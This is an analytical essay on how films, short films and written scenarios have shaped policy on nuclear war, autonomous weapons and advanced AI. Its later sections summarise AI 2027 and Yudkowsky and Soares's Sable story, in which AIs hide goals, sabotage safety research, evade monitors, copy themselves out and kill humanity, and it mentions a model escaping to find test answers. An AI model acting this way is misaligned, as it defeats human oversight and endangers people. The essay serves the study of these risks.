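Reagan saw *The Day After* on 10 October 1983, nearly six weeks before the public did. He wrote about it that day, so the evidence is better than for *WarGames*. In his *Diary Entry* (1983), he called the film "very effective" and said it "left me greatly depressed". People who tell the story often leave out the rest of the entry, where he wrote that he did not know whether the film would help the "anti nukes". He took from it the need to do "all we can to have a deterrent" so that nuclear war never happened, which was already his policy.

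On 18 November, five weeks later and two days before the broadcast, Reagan wrote that the film was anti-nuclear propaganda but that "we're going to take it over" and say it showed why the government must keep doing what it was doing. The publicity plan described earlier therefore had his support. That day he also attended a briefing on American plans for nuclear war that he had requested in October 1981, and called it "a most sobering experience". The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* adds that his aides had arranged an earlier briefing in February 1982 because they thought he knew too little about the plans.

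Military History Now (2023), a history website, credits the events of that autumn, including the film, with a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. It supports this with a quotation in which Reagan seems to both call the briefing sobering and compare it with the film, but the comparison comes from his 1990 memoirs. The diary entry mentions the film and the briefing without comparing them. Another popular piece of evidence is a telegram in which Reagan supposedly told the director, Nicholas Meyer, that the film had played a part in a later arms treaty, but Meyer has said that the telegram is a myth.

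Reagan's tone did change. On 16 January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the interests that the United States and the Soviet Union shared, and in December 1987 he signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated both countries' medium-range missiles. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in the 1990s that his policy reversed in late 1983. The usual explanation combines the approaching election with Able Archer, a NATO exercise that November which Soviet leaders feared might be preparation for a real attack. On this account, the film was at most one of several shocks within a few weeks, and nobody can isolate its effect.

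Other historians doubt that Reagan reversed his position. Granieri, in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, argues that Reagan had always detested nuclear weapons and saw rearmament as a way to obtain real reductions. Reagan proposed removing all medium-range missiles from Europe in November 1981, two years before he saw the film, and his officials were shocked that he meant it. Granieri notes that Fischer has since revised her position significantly.

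The historian Lawrence Wittner credits the peace movement. In Boston Review, he dates Reagan's best-known line, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", to April 1982. By then the White House was sending officials around the country to argue against the nuclear freeze. Congress would not pay for new missiles without arms talks, allied governments feared their own voters, and Reagan's campaign strategists saw fear of war as a serious weakness in 1984. On Wittner's account, the film could still have added to the pressure, though the surveys found that it changed few people's views on policy.

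Some writers mainly credit changes in the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and in February 1987 he agreed to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately from the Strategic Defense Initiative, which removed the main obstacle to the treaty. These explanations are compatible, since a president who wanted reductions still needed a domestic reason to hurry and a Soviet leader who would agree. None of them depends on the film having influenced Reagan. The strongest evidence against a sudden conversion is that Reagan began deploying new missiles in West Germany within days of the broadcast. Weinberg, a loyal former aide with an interest in showing that the president was consistent, goes further and says in MEL Magazine that no film changed Reagan's nuclear policy. Even when he argues in The Washington Times (2018) that *WarGames* mattered, he says only that it reinforced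 Reagan's existing fear of an accidental war.

### Eisenhower's cabinet and On the Beach

Officials can take a film seriously without being persuaded by it. In *On the Beach* (1959), the last survivors of a nuclear war wait in Australia for the fallout to reach them. President Eisenhower's cabinet discussed the film on 11 December, six days before the premiere. Leo Hoegh, who ran civil defence, complained that it would make people feel hopeless and undermine his efforts to get them to prepare. Officials drew up guidance for American posts abroad on how to answer questions about the film, including its scientific errors.

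The cabinet treated *On the Beach* as a publicity problem, as the White House later treated *The Day After*. The United States suspended nuclear tests and began talks on a test ban in 1958, before the film came out, so the film cannot have caused those policies. The cabinet's reaction is good evidence that officials expected the film to affect the public, but not that it affected the officials themselves.

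### Biden and Mission: Impossible

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the government, and told agencies to write safety standards and guidance on labelling AI-generated content. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in the Associated Press article *Biden signing new AI order* that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, who watched it with him, told them that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

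Most of the article is about other influences. Biden's science advisers and his cabinet each devoted two meetings to AI. He questioned technology executives, and in June, several weeks before the film opened, he met civil society groups in San Francisco. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The article connects these fakes to the part of the order on labelling AI content, but it doesn't connect the film, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, to any particular part.

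In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner describes how other outlets retold the anecdote with no information about the order beyond the original report. The AV Club, for example, wrote in its headline that Biden "apparently started taking AI seriously" after the film. Drezner does not deny that fiction can influence policy, but he objects that editors leave out the meetings because a Tom Cruise film attracts more readers than a science council. He also guesses from the wording of Reed's remarks that the film affected Reed more than Biden.

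Biden would almost certainly have issued the order without the film. Officials had been preparing it for months, and it built on promises that AI companies had already made to the White House. The film may have made Biden more impatient, but no published record shows that he changed a provision because of it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

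### Vance and AI 2027

The most recent prominent case is *AI 2027*, a written scenario that a former OpenAI researcher and his colleagues published in April 2025. It describes a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, and in one of its endings AI kills nearly everyone. In May, Vice President J. D. Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had "read the paper of the guy that you had on", meaning the scenario's lead author, whom Douthat had interviewed.

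Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "I don't know," Vance answered, and asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" If China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

Some readers took this as proof that the scenario had failed. *AI 2027* was meant to make officials take the danger of racing seriously, and Vance had responded with the standard argument for racing. These readers thought a policymaker who has to choose between a pause and defeat by China will always reject the pause. Others thought it remarkable that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. Washington had seen new technology as a contest with China for a decade before the scenario came out, so Vance could hardly have learned to think that way from it. On this reading, his question about China was a reasonable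 objection from somebody who had understood the idea of losing control of AI.

The second reading is fairer to what Vance said, but it does not establish that the scenario changed his mind. Douthat brought up the pause, and Vance might not have raised it himself. The only useful earlier comparison is Vance's speech in Paris that February, in which he said that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". By May he had moved from dismissing safety worries to admitting uncertainty about an emergency, though a speech to foreign governments and a long conversation with a columnist invite different tones. The administration's AI plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, did not propose a pause.

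### From a question to a policy

Of these works, *WarGames* has the strongest claim to have influenced policy. It is also the only one that prompted a president to ask a specific question that somebody could answer. The answer was ready because Ware had been giving it since 1967, and the NSA had an institution and a draft policy to support it. Reagan responded to *The Day After* by reaffirming the policy he already had. Biden's staff were well into drafting the executive order on AI when he watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*.

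Whoever has the answer ready also decides the policy, which may not be what the filmmakers wanted. *WarGames* warned against automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and the government responded by putting the NSA in charge of computer security. Campaigners who hope a film about AI will reach a president would do well to get their proposal to the president's advisers first. When Vance asked whether China would stop if the United States did, a useful reply would have been a workable way to check whether China had stopped, brought to him by an official he trusted.

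## Fiction in the campaign against autonomous weapons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons decided to seek a treaty banning them four years before anyone made a film for the campaign. Fiction affected the campaign well before that film, because journalists had been referring to *The Terminator* in their reports on these weapons since at least 2007. Researchers have studied fiction's role in this campaign, among both campaigners and the public, more closely than in any other campaign about AI.

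### Campaigners and science fiction

Scientists raised the alarm first. Noel Sharkey, a British professor of robotics, said in 2008 that he could see no way for a robot to tell soldiers from civilians, as the laws of war require. The next year he co-founded a committee of scientists and philosophers, which sought help from established disarmament groups that at first declined. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report arguing for a ban, and in April 2013 it led the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The coalition grew to 89 organisations from 50 countries, according to Scientific American's *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger*. It wanted to ban offensive weapons, but not defensive systems that fire automatically at incoming missiles. In May 2014 delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional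 Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, interviewed leaders of the campaign and attended its main events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). Many scholars had argued that popular culture influences policy, but few had watched people making policy to find out. Carpenter had already described much of what she saw in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). The disarmament groups, she wrote, had turned the scientists down because of the hype around the subject, fearing that people would dismiss it as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood fears. This fear of ridicule may have delayed the campaign by several years, whether or not it was justified.

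The campaigners chose a name, "killer robots", that invited comparison with science fiction. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of disarmament campaigns, likened this to a *Game of Thrones* character's advice to wear an insult as armour. He thought it best to mention science fiction first and then move on to the real weapons. Campaigners used "killer robots" in press releases because ordinary people understood it, but said "fully autonomous weapons" to governments and military lawyers. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham.

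At the Geneva meeting, no campaigner mentioned *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* on the floor. By Carpenter's account, the speakers who mentioned science fiction were defending the weapons and wanted to dismiss the campaign's arguments as hype. One expert opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and said he would be objective rather than "demonizing" the weapons, which Carpenter took as a jab at the campaigners.

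Carpenter was sympathetic to the campaign, and she probably overstated the contrast. In February 2014 the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, published "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" on its website. Days before the Geneva meeting she wrote "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" for Human Rights Watch. The campaigners evidently kept films out of their speeches to diplomats but were willing to use them to attract readers.

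### Testing the name and the films

In a 2013 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, the choice of wording made almost no difference to opinions about autonomous weapons. Carpenter, who described the survey on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, was testing critics' assumption that the name "killer robots" frightened the public. Half of the participants answered a question about robotic weapons, and half answered one about "lethal robots". A further question referred either to a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons or to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40% strongly, and most supported a campaign for a ban. With 500 people answering each version, though, a difference of up to about six percentage points could be due to chance, so the survey cannot rule out a small effect.

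Opposition to autonomous weapons was strongest on the far left and the far right, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. It was also concentrated among the highly educated, the well informed and members of the military, the groups that least need to rely on films for their idea of a weapon.

Kevin Young and Carpenter then tested the effect of films in a survey experiment, published in 2018 and summarised for Good Authority. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans, apparently the same one as before, said which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered this before the questions on autonomous weapons and half afterwards.

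This design uses what psychologists call priming. One group ticks *The Terminator* on a list just before judging a real weapon, so they have the film in mind, while the other group sees the list afterwards. Because the groups differ only in the order of the questions, a gap between their answers would show the effect of the reminder.

In Young and Carpenter's survey, asking about films first made no significant difference to opposition to autonomous weapons across the whole sample. Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference either, even after they adjusted for other possible influences. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, and more opposed still if the questions about films came first. Only the most devoted viewers showed this pattern.

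The films may not have caused these fans' greater opposition, since people choose what they watch, and the American panel study described earlier found no such link between science fiction and support for AI in general. The extra opposition after the reminder is better evidence, because the fans did not choose the order of the questions. However, Carpenter reported in 2014 that neither seeing the films nor being reminded of them made a significant difference. If both analyses used the same survey, the effect among fans appeared only when the researchers went back and looked at a subgroup, and such findings often fail to replicate.

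Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans opposed autonomous weapons because of what they do. Few participants mentioned science fiction when they explained their answers in their own words. Most opponents gave moral reasons, such as the need for human judgement, the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for a machine's mistakes, and the danger that a tyrant would use such machines. People do not always know where their worries came from, but these objections are reasonable whether or not films influenced them.

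Being asked about a film is also a much weaker treatment than growing up with it. *On Science Fiction and Warfare* (2018), an essay for the Estonian think tank ICDS, quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made *The Terminator*. Pollsters can't answer that with a survey, because they could hardly find a comparable group of Americans who have never heard of the film. The essay also quotes Sir Andrew Pulford, then head of the Royal Air Force, who thought a "Terminator 2-type world" in which machines make their own decisions was "undoubtedly coming".

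### Horowitz and Carpenter on how to ask

Public opinion mattered to the campaign partly because the Martens clause, which dates from an 1899 treaty on the laws of war, invokes "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons would offend that conscience, and Carpenter's 2013 survey supported the claim.

In an experiment published in 2016, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, put a version of Carpenter's question to an online sample and found that 48% opposed autonomous weapons and 38% supported them. Support was higher among participants given more context, for example that the weapons would protect American troops or would work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the public conscience.

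Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva that leading questions can produce almost any answer. She argued that an opinion survey should ask a plain question and let people explain their answers. Horowitz had also told participants only about the weapons' possible advantages. If she had told them that the weapons would run amok or slaughter civilians, she wrote, he would have been the first to complain. Finally, she argued that conscience concerns what people think is right, while Horowitz had measured how far they would set that aside when told that a weapon was useful.

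Horowitz answered that he had not claimed to measure the public conscience directly. He argued that few Americans know much about autonomous weapons, so their answers to a plain question are first reactions that politicians and campaigners can still change. He added that no question is neutral, since a pacifist may oppose autonomous weapons because they are weapons, not because they are autonomous. He had tested favourable descriptions because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and he wanted to know how firm the opposition was. He expected unfavourable descriptions to increase opposition and agreed that somebody should test this.

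Carpenter was right that Horowitz's results don't show that the public's conscience is untroubled, although lawyers disagree about what the Martens clause means and whether a poll can measure it. Horowitz's method is the better guide to politics, because a government that wants these weapons will say that they protect its soldiers, much as the Reagan White House answered *The Day After* by talking about deterrence. Researchers could also use his design to test a warning film, by showing some participants the film, giving others the military case and giving a third group both. Nobody appears to have done this with the film that the campaigners' allies released the following year.

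### Slaughterbots

Stuart Russell decided to make *Slaughterbots* after a senior Defense Department official told him at a meeting, apparently seriously, that experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that this had never been the worry. He hoped a short film would make the real concern clear and correct a misunderstanding that earlier fiction had helped to create.

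Russell wrote a one-page outline, but little of it survived. The production company, Space Digital, developed the script and had the idea of opening with a company's sales presentation. The Future of Life Institute paid for the film. The director, Stewart Sugg, says on his page about the film, *VIRAL SHORT*, that campaigners showed it in November 2017 at an event they hosted during the UN talks in Geneva.

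The film lasts just under eight minutes. A chief executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, dodges attempts to catch it and fires an explosive charge into a dummy's skull. News reports then describe an attack on the US Capitol that kills politicians from only one party, followed by massacres of students. Nobody can say who sent the drones. Russell appears at the end to say there is still time to prevent this future. The drones are entirely computer-generated, although Crowder had assumed at least one was real.

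This threat model is about misuse. Unlike in *The Terminator*, the machines do exactly what their owners want, and the danger comes from how many of them can be used at once. Killing a million people with rifles takes a great many willing soldiers, but someone with autonomous weapons only has to buy more of them. Russell compared this with the way Google serves a billion customers without employing a billion people. He said an attacker using a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots, so autonomy matters only for attacks on the scale of tens of thousands.

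Russell did not expect a treaty to stop every small group from building a few weapons, but he thought it could keep large quantities off the market. His model was the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which chemical companies have to check who their customers are and report large orders. He thought the Biological Weapons Convention was weak because it lacked such requirements. The film shows the danger in much more detail than the remedy, which Russell has only a few seconds to mention.

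CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) reported that *Slaughterbots* had more than two million views by 22 December 2017 and had prompted dozens of news stories. Four years later, the Future of Life Institute, which funded the film, put the number of views at over 70 million in *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021). It did not explain how it had counted them, and a view on a social network may last only a few seconds. Still, few films about arms control have reached anything like that many people. There seems to be no survey of what viewers believed before or after watching.

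### Scharre's criticism and the drone wars

The most thorough criticism came from Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. He worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He called the film effective propaganda and a failure as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an article by an engineer who opposes a ban, quotes the core of his case. Scharre accepted that the technology existed, but said the film assumed four other things:

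- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody will have an effective defence against them.
- Governments will be unable to keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists will be able to launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought the film's assumptions ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". He wrote that the American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and trap small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. But he conceded that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons and that nobody could prevent it.

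Russell disagreed about defences. He told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasure, and that a naval laser which destroyed one fairly large drone at a time would be little use against a swarm. Defenders could use their own drones, but would have to station them almost everywhere an attack might happen. After Scharre's article appeared, the film's makers published a point-by-point reply. Scharre answered, in a response excerpted by CNAS (2018), that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible but disagreed about how governments and other institutions would respond.

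The war in Ukraine has since tested parts of both positions. In December 2023 Ukraine's president said the country would make a million drones in 2024, according to a news report cited by Ferguson (2025). *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, an essay for a national security audience, attributes 80% of the war's casualties to drones, many of them costing about $500. Governments have mass-produced small lethal drones, as the film predicted, but they have used them mainly against soldiers, and Scharre had doubted only that governments would build them as weapons of mass destruction.

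Russell was wrong that attackers on this scale could not rely on human pilots. People flew most of the drones in the first years of the war, since one pilot can use up several in a day. But his prediction may only have been early. Jamming the radio link between pilot and drone, one of the defences Scharre recommended, gives the attacker a reason to let the drone finish the attack by itself.

The record on defences is also mixed. Both armies have hung nets over roads and vehicles, similar to Scharre's chicken wire, and companies now sell drones that hunt other drones. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) describes a 2021 test of one such product in the Utah desert against a single aeroplane-shaped drone. If drones still cause most of the casualties among soldiers who expect them and carry jammers, an unprepared university would fare much worse.

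Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, pointed to an attack by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria. He predicted that terrorists would launch more and larger drone attacks, with more autonomy and eventually with swarms, but doubted that non-state groups would reach the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. No group is known to have killed crowds of civilians picked out by face. The makers of *Slaughterbots* can fairly reply that they were describing what would happen without a treaty, and that nine years without such an attack do not make one impossible.

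In 2021 the Future of Life Institute said that events had proved its critics wrong because "slaughterbots" had already appeared on the battlefield. It was probably referring to a UN report on Libya, which mentioned a Turkish-made drone capable of attacking without an operator but did not establish that the drone had chosen its targets and killed anyone. The scholarly book *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* treats weapons beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility. It argues that gaps in knowledge about these weapons leave room for imagination, which helps explain why both sides of the debate keep returning to films.

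Scharre also worries about autonomous weapons. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he raised the possibility of a "flash war", in which opposing machines react to each other too fast for people to intervene, and compared it to the sudden stock market crashes that automated trading has caused. *Slaughterbots* does not depict this risk. A film about it would support different rules, such as limits on how quickly a system may respond without human approval.

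### The talks since the film

The talks where the film premiered ended with an agreement to continue discussions. Countries in the Non-Aligned Movement supported a ban, but the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents could block one. Russell named Russia as the most likely to do so. Over the following years, the United States, Russia and a few others prevented negotiators from drafting a treaty, and the campaign considered pursuing one outside the convention. The Future of Life Institute released a sequel, *if human: kill()*, shortly before a major review meeting in December 2021, which also ended without an agreement to negotiate a treaty.

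On 21 November 2026 governments agreed in Geneva to hold further talks aimed at developing rules on autonomous weapons within two years, but left open whether the rules would be binding. According to the Reuters report *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), published by The News International, around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse". AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), published by The New Indian Express, emphasised that the agreement opened the way to a pact, whereas the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), published by ABC News, said that efforts to establish rules had "run aground".

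There is no good evidence that *Slaughterbots* contributed to this agreement. CHAI's *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), a notice from Russell's research centre, credited the film with press coverage and discussion at think tanks, but not with any change of policy. The campaign was four years old when the film came out, and many countries already supported a ban. The United States and Russia still opposed binding rules nine years later.

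The film may have influenced delegates from other countries, some of whom could have seen it in Geneva. Researchers could ask them, as Carpenter asked the campaigners in a study published 20 months before the film. Persuading more Americans would probably have made little difference to US policy, since most already opposed the weapons in 2013 and successive administrations have still resisted a treaty.

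In December 2017, Russell put the chance of a ban within ten years at less than even. The new talks have until late 2028 to produce any rules, so he will probably be proved right.

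## Stories and scenarios written to warn about advanced AI

*Slaughterbots* showed a weapon that engineers could nearly have built in 2017. Writers who warn about superintelligence have a harder task, because nobody has built it and experts disagree about how it would behave. The most widely read scenario is *AI 2027*, which Vice President Vance discussed with Ross Douthat. It dates its events and presents them as a forecast, so readers can compare the first year and a half with what happened.

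### How the authors wrote AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work on governance at OpenAI, where he wrote internal reports on how a race to human-level AI might go. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) says he left because he thought the company was acting recklessly. He had published a shorter scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. He got many things wrong in it, but more than a year before ChatGPT he foresaw American export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason in text before they answer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, to produce the sequel.

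Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record in prediction contests, describes how the AI 2027 scenario was written in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview for a podcast on AI safety research. He wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had run an AI policy group in Washington, joined in mid-2024. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and Lifland thinks this was a large part of the scenario's success.

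The team wrote the story one period at a time, each following from the last, until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of governments and companies as a crisis develops, and collected comments from more than 100 people. They explained their reasoning on computing power, security, timing, the speed of progress and the goals an AI might acquire in supplements to the story.

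The team finished the catastrophic ending first and then wrote a hopeful one that starts from the same point. Lifland says they wanted to know what success would require and worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

### What happens in the story

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026, Agent-1 has made the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster. Chinese spies steal the next version, Agent-2, in February 2027. In March, Agent-3 becomes better at coding than any human engineer, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it.

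Agent-4 arrives in September and is better than any person at AI research, but it is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and except in a few subjects where answers could be checked, the graders could not tell an honest answer from one that only looked honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research and gain influence, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Its overseers grow suspicious when adding random noise to its workings makes it better at some safety research, which suggests it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work.

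The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and the leading Chinese company is only two months behind OpenBrain. A whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to *The New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. In one ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a superintelligence by December 2027. American and Chinese AIs agree to a sham peace deal, robots build a new economy, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the committee slows down, and OpenBrain switches to a safer design and succeeds with only a few months to spare. The result is still not a utopia, because the small group that controls the AI holds enormous power.

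This threat model is fuller than any in the six films discussed earlier. It combines misalignment with a race, and the decisive step is a vote by frightened people who cannot prove their suspicion. The causes of the disaster take up most of the story, whereas *The Day After* left them in the background.

### Which parts are forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* aimed for "predictive accuracy", according to its website, but its authors were more confident in some parts than others. They based events up to the end of 2026 largely on existing trends in computing power and test scores. For 2027, when AI starts to speed up its own development in the story, they thought progress could plausibly be five times faster or slower than they described. They compared describing a system more capable than any human to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

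Many of the later details in AI 2027 are illustrations. Lifland gives perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that an AI would acquire the particular goals of Agent-4, and says he had to pick something. He puts the chance that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone below 50%, since it would give up little by keeping people alive. The two-year wait between superintelligence and extinction was not a firm prediction. The authors say the slowdown ending is not their recommendation, although they think slowing down would be the better choice.

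The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' modal forecast at publication, meaning the single year they thought most likely for AI to overtake human experts. Their median dates, by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened, were later. The two can differ because a forecaster can give 2027 a higher probability than any other year while spreading most of the probability over the years after it.

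### Readers and viewers

Nearly a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project, and 166,000 watched an interview that Kokotajlo and Alexander gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. By July 2026 *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, put the readership in the millions. In September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project. His testimony is good evidence that the authors now have access to officials, but not that they have changed a policy.

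80,000 Hours also retold the scenario in a YouTube film with millions of views. In a comment on *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context*, the makers' review of their first two films, a reader calculated that the average viewer watched for about ten minutes. Many viewers must therefore have missed the endings. Another commenter complained that the film left out important caveats about the forecast.

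Nobody seems to have surveyed readers before and after they read *AI 2027*, so what they learned has not been measured. Lifland has the impression that many rightly concluded that powerful AI could arrive soon, but that some fixated on the year 2027, which he admits the title encouraged. He also thinks that people who came to AI safety through the scenario have a clearer threat model than those who came by other routes. That effect would be important if real, but it is an author's impression of his most interested readers.

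### The authors' later dates

Kokotajlo's median date for human-level AI was 2027 when the team started writing *AI 2027*. It moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, but the team left the story unchanged. By January 2026 his median was December 2030, and Lifland's had moved from 2031 to 2035. Several newspapers reported this as a retreat, and a *Guardian* headline said that a leading expert had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that journalists had compared the old modal year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years since publication, a smaller change than the headlines suggested.

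According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding moved earlier in April 2026, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In July he told 80,000 Hours that he expected the full automation of AI research by the end of 2028. These forecasts concern different milestones and do not form a single series, but they suggest that his view in late 2026 was closer to the original story than it had been at the start of the year.

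### How the predictions have fared

Two self-assessments compare the story with events: AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which appeared in August. The table gives the clearest results.

| In the story | What the authors found |
|---|---|
| In mid-2025 the best AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | The best score was 74.5% |
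| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI was earning about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value in October 2025 |
| The leader is three to nine months ahead of American rivals | The gap was two months at most |
| AI changes how programmers work in early 2026 | Right |
| China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of this by August |
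| The leading company can keep out top criminal hackers by mid-2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI could not yet do so |
| More Americans name AI as the country's most important problem | The chosen survey showed no rise |

Overall, the authors estimated that AI advanced at about 65% of the story's pace in 2025. When they repeated the exercise in August 2026, their estimate was 70% to 90%. At 75% of the story's pace, the automation of coding, which the story sets in March 2027, would come in mid-2027.

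The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they average the scores. Taking each of the 15 numerical predictions for 2025 separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the authors preferred the lower figure. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had studied the authors' models and expected slower progress, at first called the scenario farfetched, but a year later found many of its predictions "scarily close" to reality. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that AI companies' revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the first check.

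AI 2027 has predicted the pace of the technology well and politics less well. Its writers call their forecast of public salience their biggest error, though they wonder whether they chose the wrong survey, since people seem to them to talk about AI far more than a year ago. The steps that lead to catastrophe all happen in 2027 or later, so they cannot yet be checked against events. One event came early, however. In the story, Agent-2 becomes able to escape from its company in January 2027 but does not try. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, a real model did escape, but it was looking for the answers to its test, a much simpler motive than Agent-4's.

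### A book, a short film and some prizes

Yudkowsky and Soares put a story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic has its new AI, Sable, work on difficult mathematics problems. Sable works out that it could get more of what it wants if nobody controlled it, hides this from the people monitoring it, and copies itself to outside computers. It earns money, recruits human helpers, and releases a virus that gives people cancer, so that they depend on AI for treatment. Eventually it no longer needs humans. The threat model is misalignment made worse by commercial haste, and nothing in the story stops it. Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international ban on building superintelligence as a safeguard.

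Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that events would follow the route in their story. They usually make a comparison with chess, where a beginner can be sure of losing to a champion without being able to name the moves. The comparison only works for readers who already accept that superintelligence would be an opponent. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply published online, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the near-certainty of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The reply's author fears that this near-certainty has made the whole issue less credible. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, but the only audience whose response was measured seems to be the one at the Harvard event, and those figures cannot separate the effect of the story from that of Soares's talk.

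In *Writing Doom* (2024), a film of just under half an hour by Suzy Shepherd, the writers of a television series have to plot a season whose villain is a superintelligence. They suggest that the heroes could unplug it, or ask why it would be evil, and a new colleague who has studied machine learning explains why each idea fails. The threat model is again misalignment, but the film shows no catastrophe and instead answers objections that sceptical viewers are likely to have. This is a sensible approach, since printed counterarguments led many people to lower their estimates in the informal survey of arguments for AI risk, but nobody appears to have tested whether it works.

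Shepherd's film won the grand prize in Superintelligence Imagined, a contest that the Future of Life Institute ran for works explaining the dangers of superintelligence. In the institute's earlier Worldbuilding Contest, which offered $100,000 in prizes in 2022, entrants had to describe a 2045 in which human-level AI had existed for at least five years, no major war or global catastrophe had occurred, and the future looked bright. They supplied a timeline and short stories showing how people got there. The entries contain no threat model, but writers had to consider which institutions and inventions a good outcome would need.

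### Detail and probability

The more a story specifies, the less likely it is to come true. Suppose a version of *AI 2027* depends on five steps:

1. An American company automates coding.
2. China steals one of its models.
3. The next model is misaligned.
4. Researchers suspect this but cannot prove it.
5. A committee decides to continue anyway.

A scenario can be unlikely as a whole even when each of its steps is likely. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that they all happen is 64% for two steps, about 51% for three, 41% for four and 33% for five.

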